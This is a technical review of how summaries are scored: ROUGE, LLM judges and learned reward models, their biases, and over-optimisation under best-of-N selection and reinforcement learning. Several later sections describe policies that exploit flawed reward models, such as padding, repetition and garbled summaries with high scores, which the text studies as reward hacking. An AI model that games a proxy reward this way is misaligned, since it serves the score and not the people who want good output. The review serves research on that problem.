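A moderately good system-level correlation can come entirely from easy comparisons. Suppose five of ten summarisation systems are good and five are bad. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 match a good system with a bad one and 20 match two systems from the same group. A score that always ranks good systems above bad ones, but orders the systems within each group at random, would get about 35 pairs right. Its Kendall correlation would be 0.56, slightly better than ROUGE-1's correlation with consistency in *SummEval*, but it would do no better than chance at choosing between two good systems.

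This helps explain why Deutsch and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human judgement for systems less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. New summarisers typically beat earlier ones on CNN/DM by only 0.5 points when they were published. The gaps were much larger in a second collection of ratings, where 25 systems formed groups of low, medium and high quality about 5 ROUGE points apart. BERTScore and a score based on answering questions about the summary also did much worse when the systems were similar.

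Using more test articles makes a ROUGE ranking of systems more precise, but the ranking can still be wrong. When systems were ranked by automatic scores on two random samples of 100 articles, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.8. When Deutsch and colleagues used all 11,490 test articles, the rankings hardly changed from one sample to the next, and the variance of the systems' average scores fell by about 99%.

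Human rankings were noisy too. Even with all the rated articles, rankings from two samples of human judgements had a correlation of at most about 0.80 to 0.85, which makes it harder to measure how well any score works on close pairs. Scoring the full test set narrowed the confidence intervals for system-level correlations by 51% on *SummEval* and by 16% on the other collection. Narrowing them much further would require more consistent human ratings.

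### Summaries that people rate highly

The problem matters more as summarisers improve, because the important comparisons are then between good systems. According to Fabbri and Kryściński, Maxime Peyrard found in 2019 that standard scores agreed with one another on summaries of the quality typical of older summarisation contests, but differed widely on the higher-scoring summaries that newer systems produced.

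Disagreement between two scores limits how well they can predict human preferences on average, even if nobody has rated the summaries. If the scores rank a fraction q of summary pairs differently, only one of them can match the human preference on each of those pairs, so their average agreement with people is at most 1 − q/2. For example, if they disagree on 40% of pairs, they cannot both agree with people on more than 80%. Peyrard's result does not show which scores fail, and he called for human ratings of modern summaries to settle that.

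The mismatch between ROUGE scores and human preferences was clearer with large language models. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this, including a 2022 study of news summaries by Goyal, Li and Durrett. People strongly preferred summaries by prompted models such as GPT-3 to those by earlier models trained on summarisation datasets, but the GPT-3 summaries had much lower ROUGE scores. This fits the earlier evidence that ROUGE favours models trained to write like the highlights.

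Human-written summaries may also no longer be better than those by language models. *References Matter* (2025) reports that people typically rated language models' summaries above human-written references, and notes that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found the same for news in 2024. In the 2025 study, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The last column gives the ROUGE-1 score against five references.

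| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 43.5 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | – |

The models' advantage over people is smaller than the general statement suggests. Their average score is higher in 9 of the 16 comparisons, lower in 6 and equal in one. The models score higher on coherence and fluency, but the people's summaries score slightly higher than the four models' average on consistency and relevance.

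ROUGE-1 ranks the four models in the same order as the human ratings for consistency. But GPT-4o has the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest ratings for coherence and relevance. ROUGE-1 orders three of the six pairs of models correctly for relevance and two for coherence. With only four models, the perfect match on consistency could easily be luck. If the rankings were random and independent, a perfect match on at least one of the four qualities would happen about one time in six. The researchers did not calculate system-level correlations for these documents because there were too few systems.

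At the level of individual summaries, reference-based scores such as ROUGE correlated weakly with the ratings for the older systems in *SummEval*, and adding references strengthened the correlations. The correlations were even weaker for the language models' summaries, and adding references did not strengthen them. Some of this decline would be expected with any score, because the ratings in the table are all above 4 and leave little variation to predict.

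### How the choice of reference changes the ranking

ROUGE remains popular despite these results. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE. It then tested whether a different reference would have led to a different conclusion.

Their main test used the 100 *SummEval* articles, each with the original highlights and ten crowd-written summaries as references. They drew one reference at random for each article, ranked 20 summarisation systems by their scores against those references, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average Kendall correlation between two such rankings and the share of system pairs that changed order, which is calculated from that correlation.

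| Score | Correlation between rankings | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 31% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 25% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 22% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 19% |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 12% |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 11% |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 7% |

BLEU is a word-overlap score from machine translation. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and BLEURT is a language model trained on human judgements to compare a text with a reference. METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore are more stable because they give at least some credit when the same content is worded differently.

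With ROUGE-1, a quarter of the pairs changed order when a different person's summary served as the reference. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed 5 to 10 references to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging ROUGE over the references worked better than taking the best match.

The effect is this large partly because there were few articles, and rankings based on 11,490 articles should change much less. But systematic differences would remain, because the CNN/DM highlights share a style that other people's summaries do not. When the researchers scored the highlights against the ten crowd-written summaries, the highlights almost always had lower word-overlap scores than every machine-written summary.

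Human summaries of the same article also differ widely in ROUGE. The researchers scored each human summary against all the others for the same article. On average, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores were about 35 points apart, while the scores of summaries written by competing systems covered less than 20 points.

A score can be stable across references without being accurate. Ranking summarisers by length would give the same order with any reference, but length has a correlation of only 0.16 with relevance in *SummEval*. BLEURT, the most stable score in the table, generally predicted the ratings of individual summaries worse than ROUGE with one reference, and overtook the word-overlap scores only with more. Reward models avoid this source of instability because they use no reference, though the choice of labelers can affect them similarly.

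### A comparison across seven datasets

In the broadest recent comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 automatic metrics on seven sets of human ratings, covering news, Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and patents. They also tested LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to rate or compare texts without training on labels for the task. Three small judges (7 to 32 billion parameters) rated each summary, and the researchers combined their scores, for example by majority vote.

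These are the Kendall correlations for the three news datasets. The last two columns use only ratings of factual accuracy, for summaries of CNN/DM articles and of BBC articles in the XSum dataset.

| Score | *SummEval*: consistency | *SummEval*: relevance | *SummEval*: coherence | *SummEval*: fluency | CNN/DM: accuracy | XSum: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
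| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| SummaC | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| LLM judges, majority vote | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

SummaC uses a model trained to recognise whether one text logically follows from another. It was better than ROUGE at finding factual errors, as its design would suggest, but its scores had almost no correlation with coherence ratings. Each accuracy column covers a single summariser, so its correlations are calculated across individual summaries. The *SummEval* figures appear to be system-level, which tends to produce higher correlations.

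On XSum, ROUGE scores had no useful correlation with factual accuracy. One wrong name or number can make a one-sentence summary false while leaving most of its words unchanged.

However, Nguyen and colleagues may well have compared each summary with the article itself, in which case their ROUGE scores measured copying rather than overlap with reference summaries. They do not say which text they used for the comparison, and they describe their focus as evaluation without references. For *SummEval*, they report a correlation of 0.55 between ROUGE-L and consistency, while Fabbri and Kryściński found 0.15 with 11 references. Their four ROUGE-L correlations are much closer to those for the length of copied passages: 0.55 against 0.65 for consistency, 0.32 against 0.29 for relevance, 0.12 against 0.16 for coherence and 0.31 against 0.39 for fluency.

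The same doubt applies to patents, the only field where they think ROUGE remains useful. They report a correlation of 0.80 between ROUGE-1 and accuracy and argue that exact terminology matters in legal text. But the patent summaries came from only six models, and none of ROUGE's correlations there was statistically significant. Several of the models mostly copied phrases from the patents, which would raise accuracy, and would also raise ROUGE if the summaries were compared with the patents themselves.

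On the ratings of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.19 with accuracy, 0.29 with coverage and 0.08 with coherence. The majority vote of the LLM judges was only moderately better, at 0.29, 0.33 and 0.16, so the judges' large lead on *SummEval* does not hold on every dataset.

### How well LLM judges track ratings

On *SummEval*, the majority vote of the LLM judges also correlated better with human ratings of consistency, relevance and coherence than the reward model that Gooding and Mansoor trained on randomly selected Reddit pairs. For fluency the two were equal. The judges had no training on human comparisons of summaries. The difference of 0.15 on consistency is not conclusive, since it corresponds to about nine of the 120 system pairs. The reward model was also scoring news summaries, which it had not been trained on.

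The three judges' Kendall correlations for coherence ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2-7B to 0.76 for a 32-billion-parameter model, but Qwen2-7B had the highest correlation for consistency, at 0.78. Nguyen and colleagues overstate the judges' lead for the accuracy of CNN/DM summaries. They report an improvement of 0.17 over the best conventional metric, but their results include a metric with a correlation of 0.57, which reduces the improvement to 0.08.

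The judges did worse on longer documents. For scientific papers, their best correlation with accuracy was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for SummaC. For government reports, no judge or combination of judges had a useful correlation with coverage, while the best conventional metric reached 0.58.

Nguyen and colleagues report that these documents average about 27,000 words, but they probably counted characters. They also report an average of 227 words for the Reddit summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues trained their models to write in a few dozen tokens. If the figures are character counts, the long documents have perhaps 4,500 words, and these small judge models began to fail on texts of ordinary length.

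Larger judges give more consistent results. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on summaries of 150 documents, 25 each from news, government reports, medical papers, hotel and travel bookings, meetings and interviews. They used the documents in English and in Chinese translation.

Annotators made a series of small decisions about each summary rather than giving a general impression. They checked each sentence for factual errors, which gave a percentage for faithfulness. They also checked which sentences contained each of a list of key facts from the document. Completeness depends on how many key facts the summary includes, and conciseness on how much of the summary is devoted to them. The table gives summary-level Pearson correlations between the judges' percentages and the annotators',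 with English before the slash and Chinese after it.

| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

Most judges were better at recognising missing content than factual errors, and no judge was best at everything. People also found factual errors harder. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.79 for matching key facts. Noisier labels may therefore explain some of the judges' weakness on faithfulness.

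Llama 3.1 (70B), one of the judges, also gave the annotators arguments for and against each sentence's accuracy, along with a tentative verdict. This could have biased the human labels toward Llama's verdicts, although Llama had the lowest correlation for faithfulness in both languages. Two experts rechecked a sample of the labels, which had a balanced accuracy of 93% against the experts' verdicts. Balanced accuracy was 80% for an earlier benchmark whose annotators saw only one machine-generated opinion, and about 95% of its wrong labels matched that opinion.

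The mixture of summarisers probably raised all of these correlations. Seven of the eight English summarisers had average faithfulness scores between 78% and 89%, while the eighth, an older model called mT5, had 12%. Any judge that recognises mT5's summaries as bad gets much of its correlation from them, just as ROUGE benefits from easy pairs of systems. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of how well the judges would separate two good summaries of the same story.

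## Tests with deliberately altered summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries that people or simple programs had altered on purpose. The larger model nearly always scored a summary higher than a version that swapped the roles of the people described. ROUGE-1 does worse on this test because it gives the same score to every ordering of the same words. But the larger model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter, and it often scored a title written twice above the title alone.

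Two ordinary summaries of a post differ in length, wording, coverage and accuracy at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected their scores. In an altered pair, one summary is a copy of the other with a single change. The researchers know in advance which version should score higher, and they count how often it does.

### Edits meant to improve a summary

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, which were either references or outputs of a supervised model. Other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The table shows how often people preferred the edited version and how often the reward models scored it higher.

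| Effect of the edit | People | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures of 82.8% for the larger model and 84.1% for people on all edits. On edits that shortened the summary, it gives 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. In both sets, people rejected about one in seven of all edits, so even a measure that matched their preferences perfectly would not score every edited summary above the original.

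The larger model's overall rate is within two points of people's, but the mix of edits helped it. That rate is a weighted average of 66.0% for edits that shortened the summary and 89.2% for edits that lengthened it, which implies that about 76% of the edits made the summary longer. A score that always chose the longer version would therefore have preferred the edit about 76% of the time. On the shortening edits, which are a harder test, the model was ten points below people.

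People also preferred edits that lengthened a summary more often than edits that shortened one, by 12 points, perhaps because adding a missing fact usually helps more than cutting a needless one. The gap was 23 points for the larger model.

The model was also poor at recognising additions that people disliked. On lengthening edits, it agreed with individual labelers 80.2% of the time. They would agree about 80% of the time (0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114) even if the cases where the model favoured the original summary were unrelated to the cases where labelers did. On shortening edits, the same calculation gives 58%, and the actual agreement was 65.5%. The comparison is approximate because the agreement rates exclude pairs on which the labeler was uncertain.

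Some edits changed only a word or two. In one post, a girl turned out not to like the poster, and the summary said the poster did not like her. An editor corrected it to say the poster still liked her, and the score rose by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that people prefer the correction. In another post, a friend smashed the poster's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. The summary said the poster had lost a good friend. The editor changed "friend" to "phone", and the score fell by 0.64.

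Stiennon and colleagues published seven small edits to summaries, and the reward model's score moved in the right direction for six of them. They drew these examples from edits that had changed the score by more than 0.5, so the sample excludes edits that barely affected it.

### Reversed roles, shuffled sentences and padding

For other tests, the researchers made a version of the summary that should be worse. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model scored the better version higher.

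| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Three random sentences, in order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Title of the post | Same title, written twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
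| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

The result for reversed roles (92.9% and 97.2% in the main text) is good evidence that the reward model uses the post. A summary that swaps who cheated on whom is usually as fluent as the original and exactly as long, so a model that judged only plausibility would seldom detect the swap. Both models did worse on shuffled sentences, though some shuffled texts may read almost as well as the originals.

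The larger model scored the title written twice above the title written once in about 42% of cases, even though the repetition adds no information. The smaller model did so in only 15%.

The larger reward model did worse than the smaller one on the previous alteration but better when the alteration was a needless question. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher on almost two thirds of pairs, and the larger model did so on a quarter. The smaller model had probably learned to favor closing questions because most of its training posts were about relationships, and many of those ask for advice.

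Length had a similar effect when summaries were copied from the post. The larger model scored the reference summary above the post's first two sentences 73.8% of the time, but above its first three only 56.4%. The third sentence may have added useful information, so this is weaker evidence of a length bias than the result with the repeated title.

### The same changes under ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues noted that shuffling sentences has little effect on scores like ROUGE, but gave no figures. To see why, suppose the reference is "My sister lent my brother money for a car. They no longer speak. I feel caught in the middle." A policy writes "My sister lent my brother money. Now they refuse to talk. I am stuck in the middle." The table compares this summary with three altered versions, again using F1 and ignoring capitals and punctuation.

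| Version of the summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Roles reversed: "My brother lent my sister money." | No | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| First sentence moved to the end | Yes, but confusing | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Reworded: "My brother borrowed money from my sister." | Yes | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The original summary has 17 words, the reference has 19, and they share 11, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 11 ÷ (17 + 19), or 0.61. Reordering the words changes none of these numbers, so swapping two names in a summary never changes its ROUGE-1 score.

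An edit affects ROUGE-2 only where it changes which words are next to each other. Shuffling three sentences breaks at most the two word pairs that cross a sentence boundary, and here neither pair was in the reference. Swapping the brother and sister breaks two of the seven matching pairs. In a longer summary with more matches, the same swap would lower the score by a smaller proportion. ROUGE-L is more sensitive to order, but it penalises harmlessly moving a sentence more than making the false claim about the loan.

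On all three variants, the reversed summary also scores higher than the accurate rewording. With a different reference, it can even outscore the true original. If the poster had written "My brother owes my sister money for a car" and left the rest unchanged, the reversed summary would have a ROUGE-2 of 0.29 and the original only 0.24, because the words "sister money" occur in the reference and the reversed summary but not in the original.

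### Length and style biases in later reward models

Later research on surface biases mostly concerns reward models for chatbot answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets of questions and conversations. Scores correlated with answer length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Training a policy with length as its only reward reproduced most of the apparent gains from the learned reward.

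Singhal and colleagues also balanced the training data so that the preferred answer was not usually the longer one. On web questions, this lowered the correlation between answer length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On synthetic conversations, the correlation hardly changed. Such correlations cannot show whether a reward model is biased toward length or whether the longer answers are actually better.

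Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For length, a language model rewrote an answer to be longer, then rewrote the result to remove the extra length. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that other traces of rewriting would not affect the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, and their choices often differed from those of the majority of the judges.

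The reward models also disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested for needless jargon or vagueness. They preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but this preference caused few errors because people liked lists too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models to see whether style could lead them to prefer a wrong answer. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine pairs. Even the best models struggled to beat guessing on the hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

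Newer models still have this problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on the hard pairs and found accuracies from 44.6% to 60.0%, with an average of 52.5%. Editing only the last layer of each model, to make the score depend less on features such as length and confidence, raised the average to 60.8%. The models therefore already contained some information about which answer was right, but style had influenced their scores more.

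Some newer models have the opposite length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each model compared a wrong answer with a concise right answer, and then with a wordy right answer almost three times as long. A model without a length bias should be equally accurate in both tests.

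DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than guessing when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but usually chose the right answer when it was much longer. Several newer models, including some from Skywork and AllenAI, penalised wordiness enough to prefer some concise wrong answers to wordy right ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length. All five models in their study scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with an expression of doubt.

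Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, found the usual bias towards longer answers in the AllenAI model, which had penalised wordy mathematics. They took pairs of answers that people had compared, shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, then kept only the pairs on which a strong language model still agreed with the original human choice. The AllenAI model got 38.2% of the pairs it had previously judged correctly wrong after the changes. Its length bias evidently depends on the task, so a correction that works for mathematics could make its scores worse elsewhere.

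Better training data seems to help. In the same test, a Skywork reward model from an earlier series changed from right to wrong on 22.2% of pairs, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for two models from the next series, which had larger and more carefully filtered training data. Attractive formatting still misled those two on about a fifth of pairs. Accuracy on unaltered pairs did little to predict such errors. The AllenAI model and one of the newer Skywork models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but the AllenAI model was misled twice as often across all the biases tested.

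Reward models' scores can also change when an edit should make no difference. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of change to an existing set of prompts and answers, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Most of them affected the better and worse answers equally. On chat answers, the accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points, and some of that loss may be legitimate, because an automatic paraphrase can change the meaning.

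### How often these errors matter

An altered pair shows how a score responds to a particular fault, but not how often that fault occurs. Failing on 42% of repeated titles would not matter in practice if no summariser ever wrote a title twice. A model that detects a complete reversal of roles may still miss a subtler mistake, such as attributing one remark to the wrong person. The later benchmarks provide less direct evidence because they test answers to questions instead of summaries. Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that length bias is harder to measure on open-ended writing.

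The agreement figures for unaltered Reddit summaries allow a rough check of preferences for length. The table shows how often labelers and the 6.7B reward model preferred the longer of two summaries from the same policy, with standard errors.

| Policy | Labelers | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 2.3 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 60.3 ± 1.1 |
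| 6.7B human-feedback model | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 59.8 ± 2.2 |

The reward model's excess preference for length was between zero and four points, and only the difference for the 6.7B supervised model was clearly larger than the margin of error. The bias on ordinary pairs was therefore much smaller than the ten-point shortfall on shortening edits might suggest. Errors could still cancel out in these totals if the model favoured the longer summary on some pairs where people preferred the shorter one, and the reverse on others. The frequencies can also change once a policy trains on the score, because longer summaries that earn higher rewards become more common.

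## What people think of summaries chosen or trained by each score

When Stiennon and colleagues used each score to choose the best of many summaries, people preferred the summaries chosen using reward models to those chosen using ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues got a similar result with summarisers trained on the two scores, though people rated summaries of only 20 or 30 articles. Optimising either score too far can make people like the summaries less even as the score keeps rising. This over-optimisation began sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models.

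### Why selection is a harder test than agreement

Researchers measure how often a score agrees with people's preferences on pairs of summaries chosen without using the score. When the score is used to pick the best of many summaries, its top pick is probably better than average, but the score is also likely to overrate it.

Suppose a score equals a summary's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Both are normally distributed, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two such scores, each used to pick the best of 64 summaries.

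| | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs put in the right order | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of the chosen summary | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Its average quality | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Its average error | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The first score overstates the quality of its choice by a factor of two and the second by a factor of ten. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

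expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under these assumptions, a larger search always finds better summaries on average, even with the worse score. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors are of another kind, such as rare but very large ones.

For example, suppose that one summary in 1,000 repeats itself in a way that earns an extremely high score. Only 0.2% of random pairs would contain such a summary, so these summaries would barely affect the agreement rate. But a set of 64 summaries would have a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 2,048 would have an 87% chance. Whenever a set did, picking the highest-scoring summary would select a repetitive one.

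### Choosing from up to 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues drew N summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. They tried N up to 2,048 and scored the summaries with either ROUGE or one of three reward models: the final 1.3B and 6.7B models, and an earlier 1.3B model trained on about three quarters as much data. Labelers then judged the chosen summaries.

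As N increased, human preference for summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than preference for summaries chosen by any reward model. After the peak, the summaries chosen by ROUGE also got worse much faster. Stiennon and colleagues published these results as curves and did not list the preference rates.

ROUGE did worse than the reward models, even though only ROUGE used each post's reference summary. Drawing 2,048 samples is far too few to reproduce the reference's wording, as an unlimited search for a higher ROUGE score eventually would, and many of the extra matches found are probably coincidences.

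The final reward models also had an advantage, because labelers had a chance to correct some of the errors that appear when a reward model picks the summary. About 11,900 of the roughly 65,000 training comparisons included a best-of-N summary chosen by an earlier reward model. The earlier 1.3B model learned from fewer such comparisons, about 7,700, and still did better than ROUGE.

In other respects best-of-N treats the scores equally. It uses only the order in which a score ranks the summaries, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 while a reward model's output has no fixed range. The same N also moves the policy the same distance from its starting point, whichever score does the choosing. Measured by KL divergence, with natural logarithms, that distance is:

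KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, let u be a summary's position in the policy's score ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A summary is the best of N only if the other N − 1 samples rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the chosen summaries, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The formula assumes that no two samples tie.

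For N = 64, log N is 4.16 and (N − 1)/N is 0.98, so the distance is about 3.2.

| N | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Each further eightfold increase in the number of samples adds only about 2 to the distance, so pushing a score very far with best-of-N takes a lot of computation.

### Training against a reward model

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. To limit the movement, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each summary:

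R = r − β × log(probability under the trained policy ÷ probability under the supervised model)

If β is 0.05 and the trained policy is 100 times as likely as the supervised model to write a given summary, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(100), or about 0.23. A smaller β lets training move the policy further from the supervised model to reach a high score.

The researchers trained policies against an early 1.3B reward model at a range of penalty strengths, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with the references. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but human preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

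Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the final distance from 3.8 to 19.0. The most heavily optimised policy reached a distance of about 250, which best-of-N would need roughly 10^109 samples to match.

That policy's summaries are barely English. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts repeat many of the same words, including "negatively effecting", and the same run of three question marks. The pleas may reflect, in exaggerated form, the preference for closing questions that the final 1.3B reward model showed on altered summaries. Stiennon and colleagues thought the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

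When best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. This suggests that distance alone doesn't determine how much optimisation damages the summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on ROUGE, but they cite their best-of-N results and 2017 work by Paulus, Xiong and Socher as evidence that ROUGE can also be over-optimised.

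### Summarisers trained on ROUGE and on a learned reward

Böhm and colleagues compared trained summarisers. Their learned reward had matched human ratings of news summaries more closely than ROUGE did, and they used it to train two systems on CNN/DM articles.

The first system, NeuralTD, builds a summary by copying sentences from the article. Five people rated, on a scale from 1 to 3, its summaries of 30 articles and those of two sentence-copying systems trained on ROUGE. The ROUGE-1 scores are for the full test set.

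| System | Reward in training | Average human rating | Articles on which it was rated highest | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned | 2.52 | 70% | 39.6 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 2.27 | 33% | 40.0 |
| ExtAbsRL, copying only | ROUGE | 1.66 | 7% | 41.5 |

(The percentages add up to more than 100 because of ties.)

ROUGE ranks the three systems in the opposite order to people. Böhm and colleagues think ExtAbsRL scored highest on ROUGE because its summaries were longer, at 94.5 tokens against 85.6 for NeuralTD and 83.4 for Refresh. They also report that four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences and that people rated these four only 1.2 on average. Leaving them out would raise ExtAbsRL's average rating only to about 1.7, so repetition explains little of its low rating.

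NeuralTD's lead over Refresh is statistically significant (p = 0.0088), but the reward may not fully explain it. NeuralTD trains a new policy for every article, while the other two apply one policy to all articles. It also received a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. The researchers set that amount after looking at summaries produced with different bonuses. Labelers in the later OpenAI project rated the first three sentences of news articles very highly, so the bonus alone could have raised NeuralTD's ratings.

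The second experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. It used ExtAbsRL, a system that selects sentences and then rewrites them. Böhm and colleagues trained the sentence selector either on ROUGE, as in the original system, or on their learned reward, and kept the same rewriting model. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles.

| Reward | Average human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher | ROUGE-1 |
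|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 1.75 | 15% | 40.9 |
| Learned | 2.20 | 75% | 39.2 |

The version with the learned reward also had a length limit. It had to stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. The researchers chose that limit because the original system's summaries were about that long, so it kept length from distorting the comparison. But it also made this version partly dependent on references.

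The percentages correspond to 15 articles on which the learned reward won, three on which ROUGE won and two ties. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. This is consistent with the researchers' test of the average ratings (p = 0.0057). The size of the advantage is much less certain. Excluding ties, the 95% confidence interval for the learned reward's win rate runs from about 61% to 94%.

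These calculations account only for the chance involved in picking 20 articles. Three other raters might have weighed accuracy or repetition differently, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse summariser.

Six of the 20 summaries from the version trained on ROUGE contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the version trained on the learned reward. Both versions sometimes made factual errors. The learned reward could do little about these because it was not used to train the rewriting model. In one summary, the boxer Mayweather promised to be on time for a fight, but in the article his opponent, Pacquiao, made the promise.

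Small tests of older systems provide some evidence against the NeurIPS reviewer's suggestion that training on ROUGE might work as well as training on a learned reward model. Best-of-N results provide broader evidence against it, but they don't test reinforcement learning on ROUGE.

### How over-optimisation grows

Later studies of over-optimisation, by Gao and colleagues among others, compared learned rewards with one another but not with ROUGE. They also used a model in place of human judges, because measuring human preference at many points during optimisation is expensive.

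Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons of responses to general instructions, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

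Gold scores rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)
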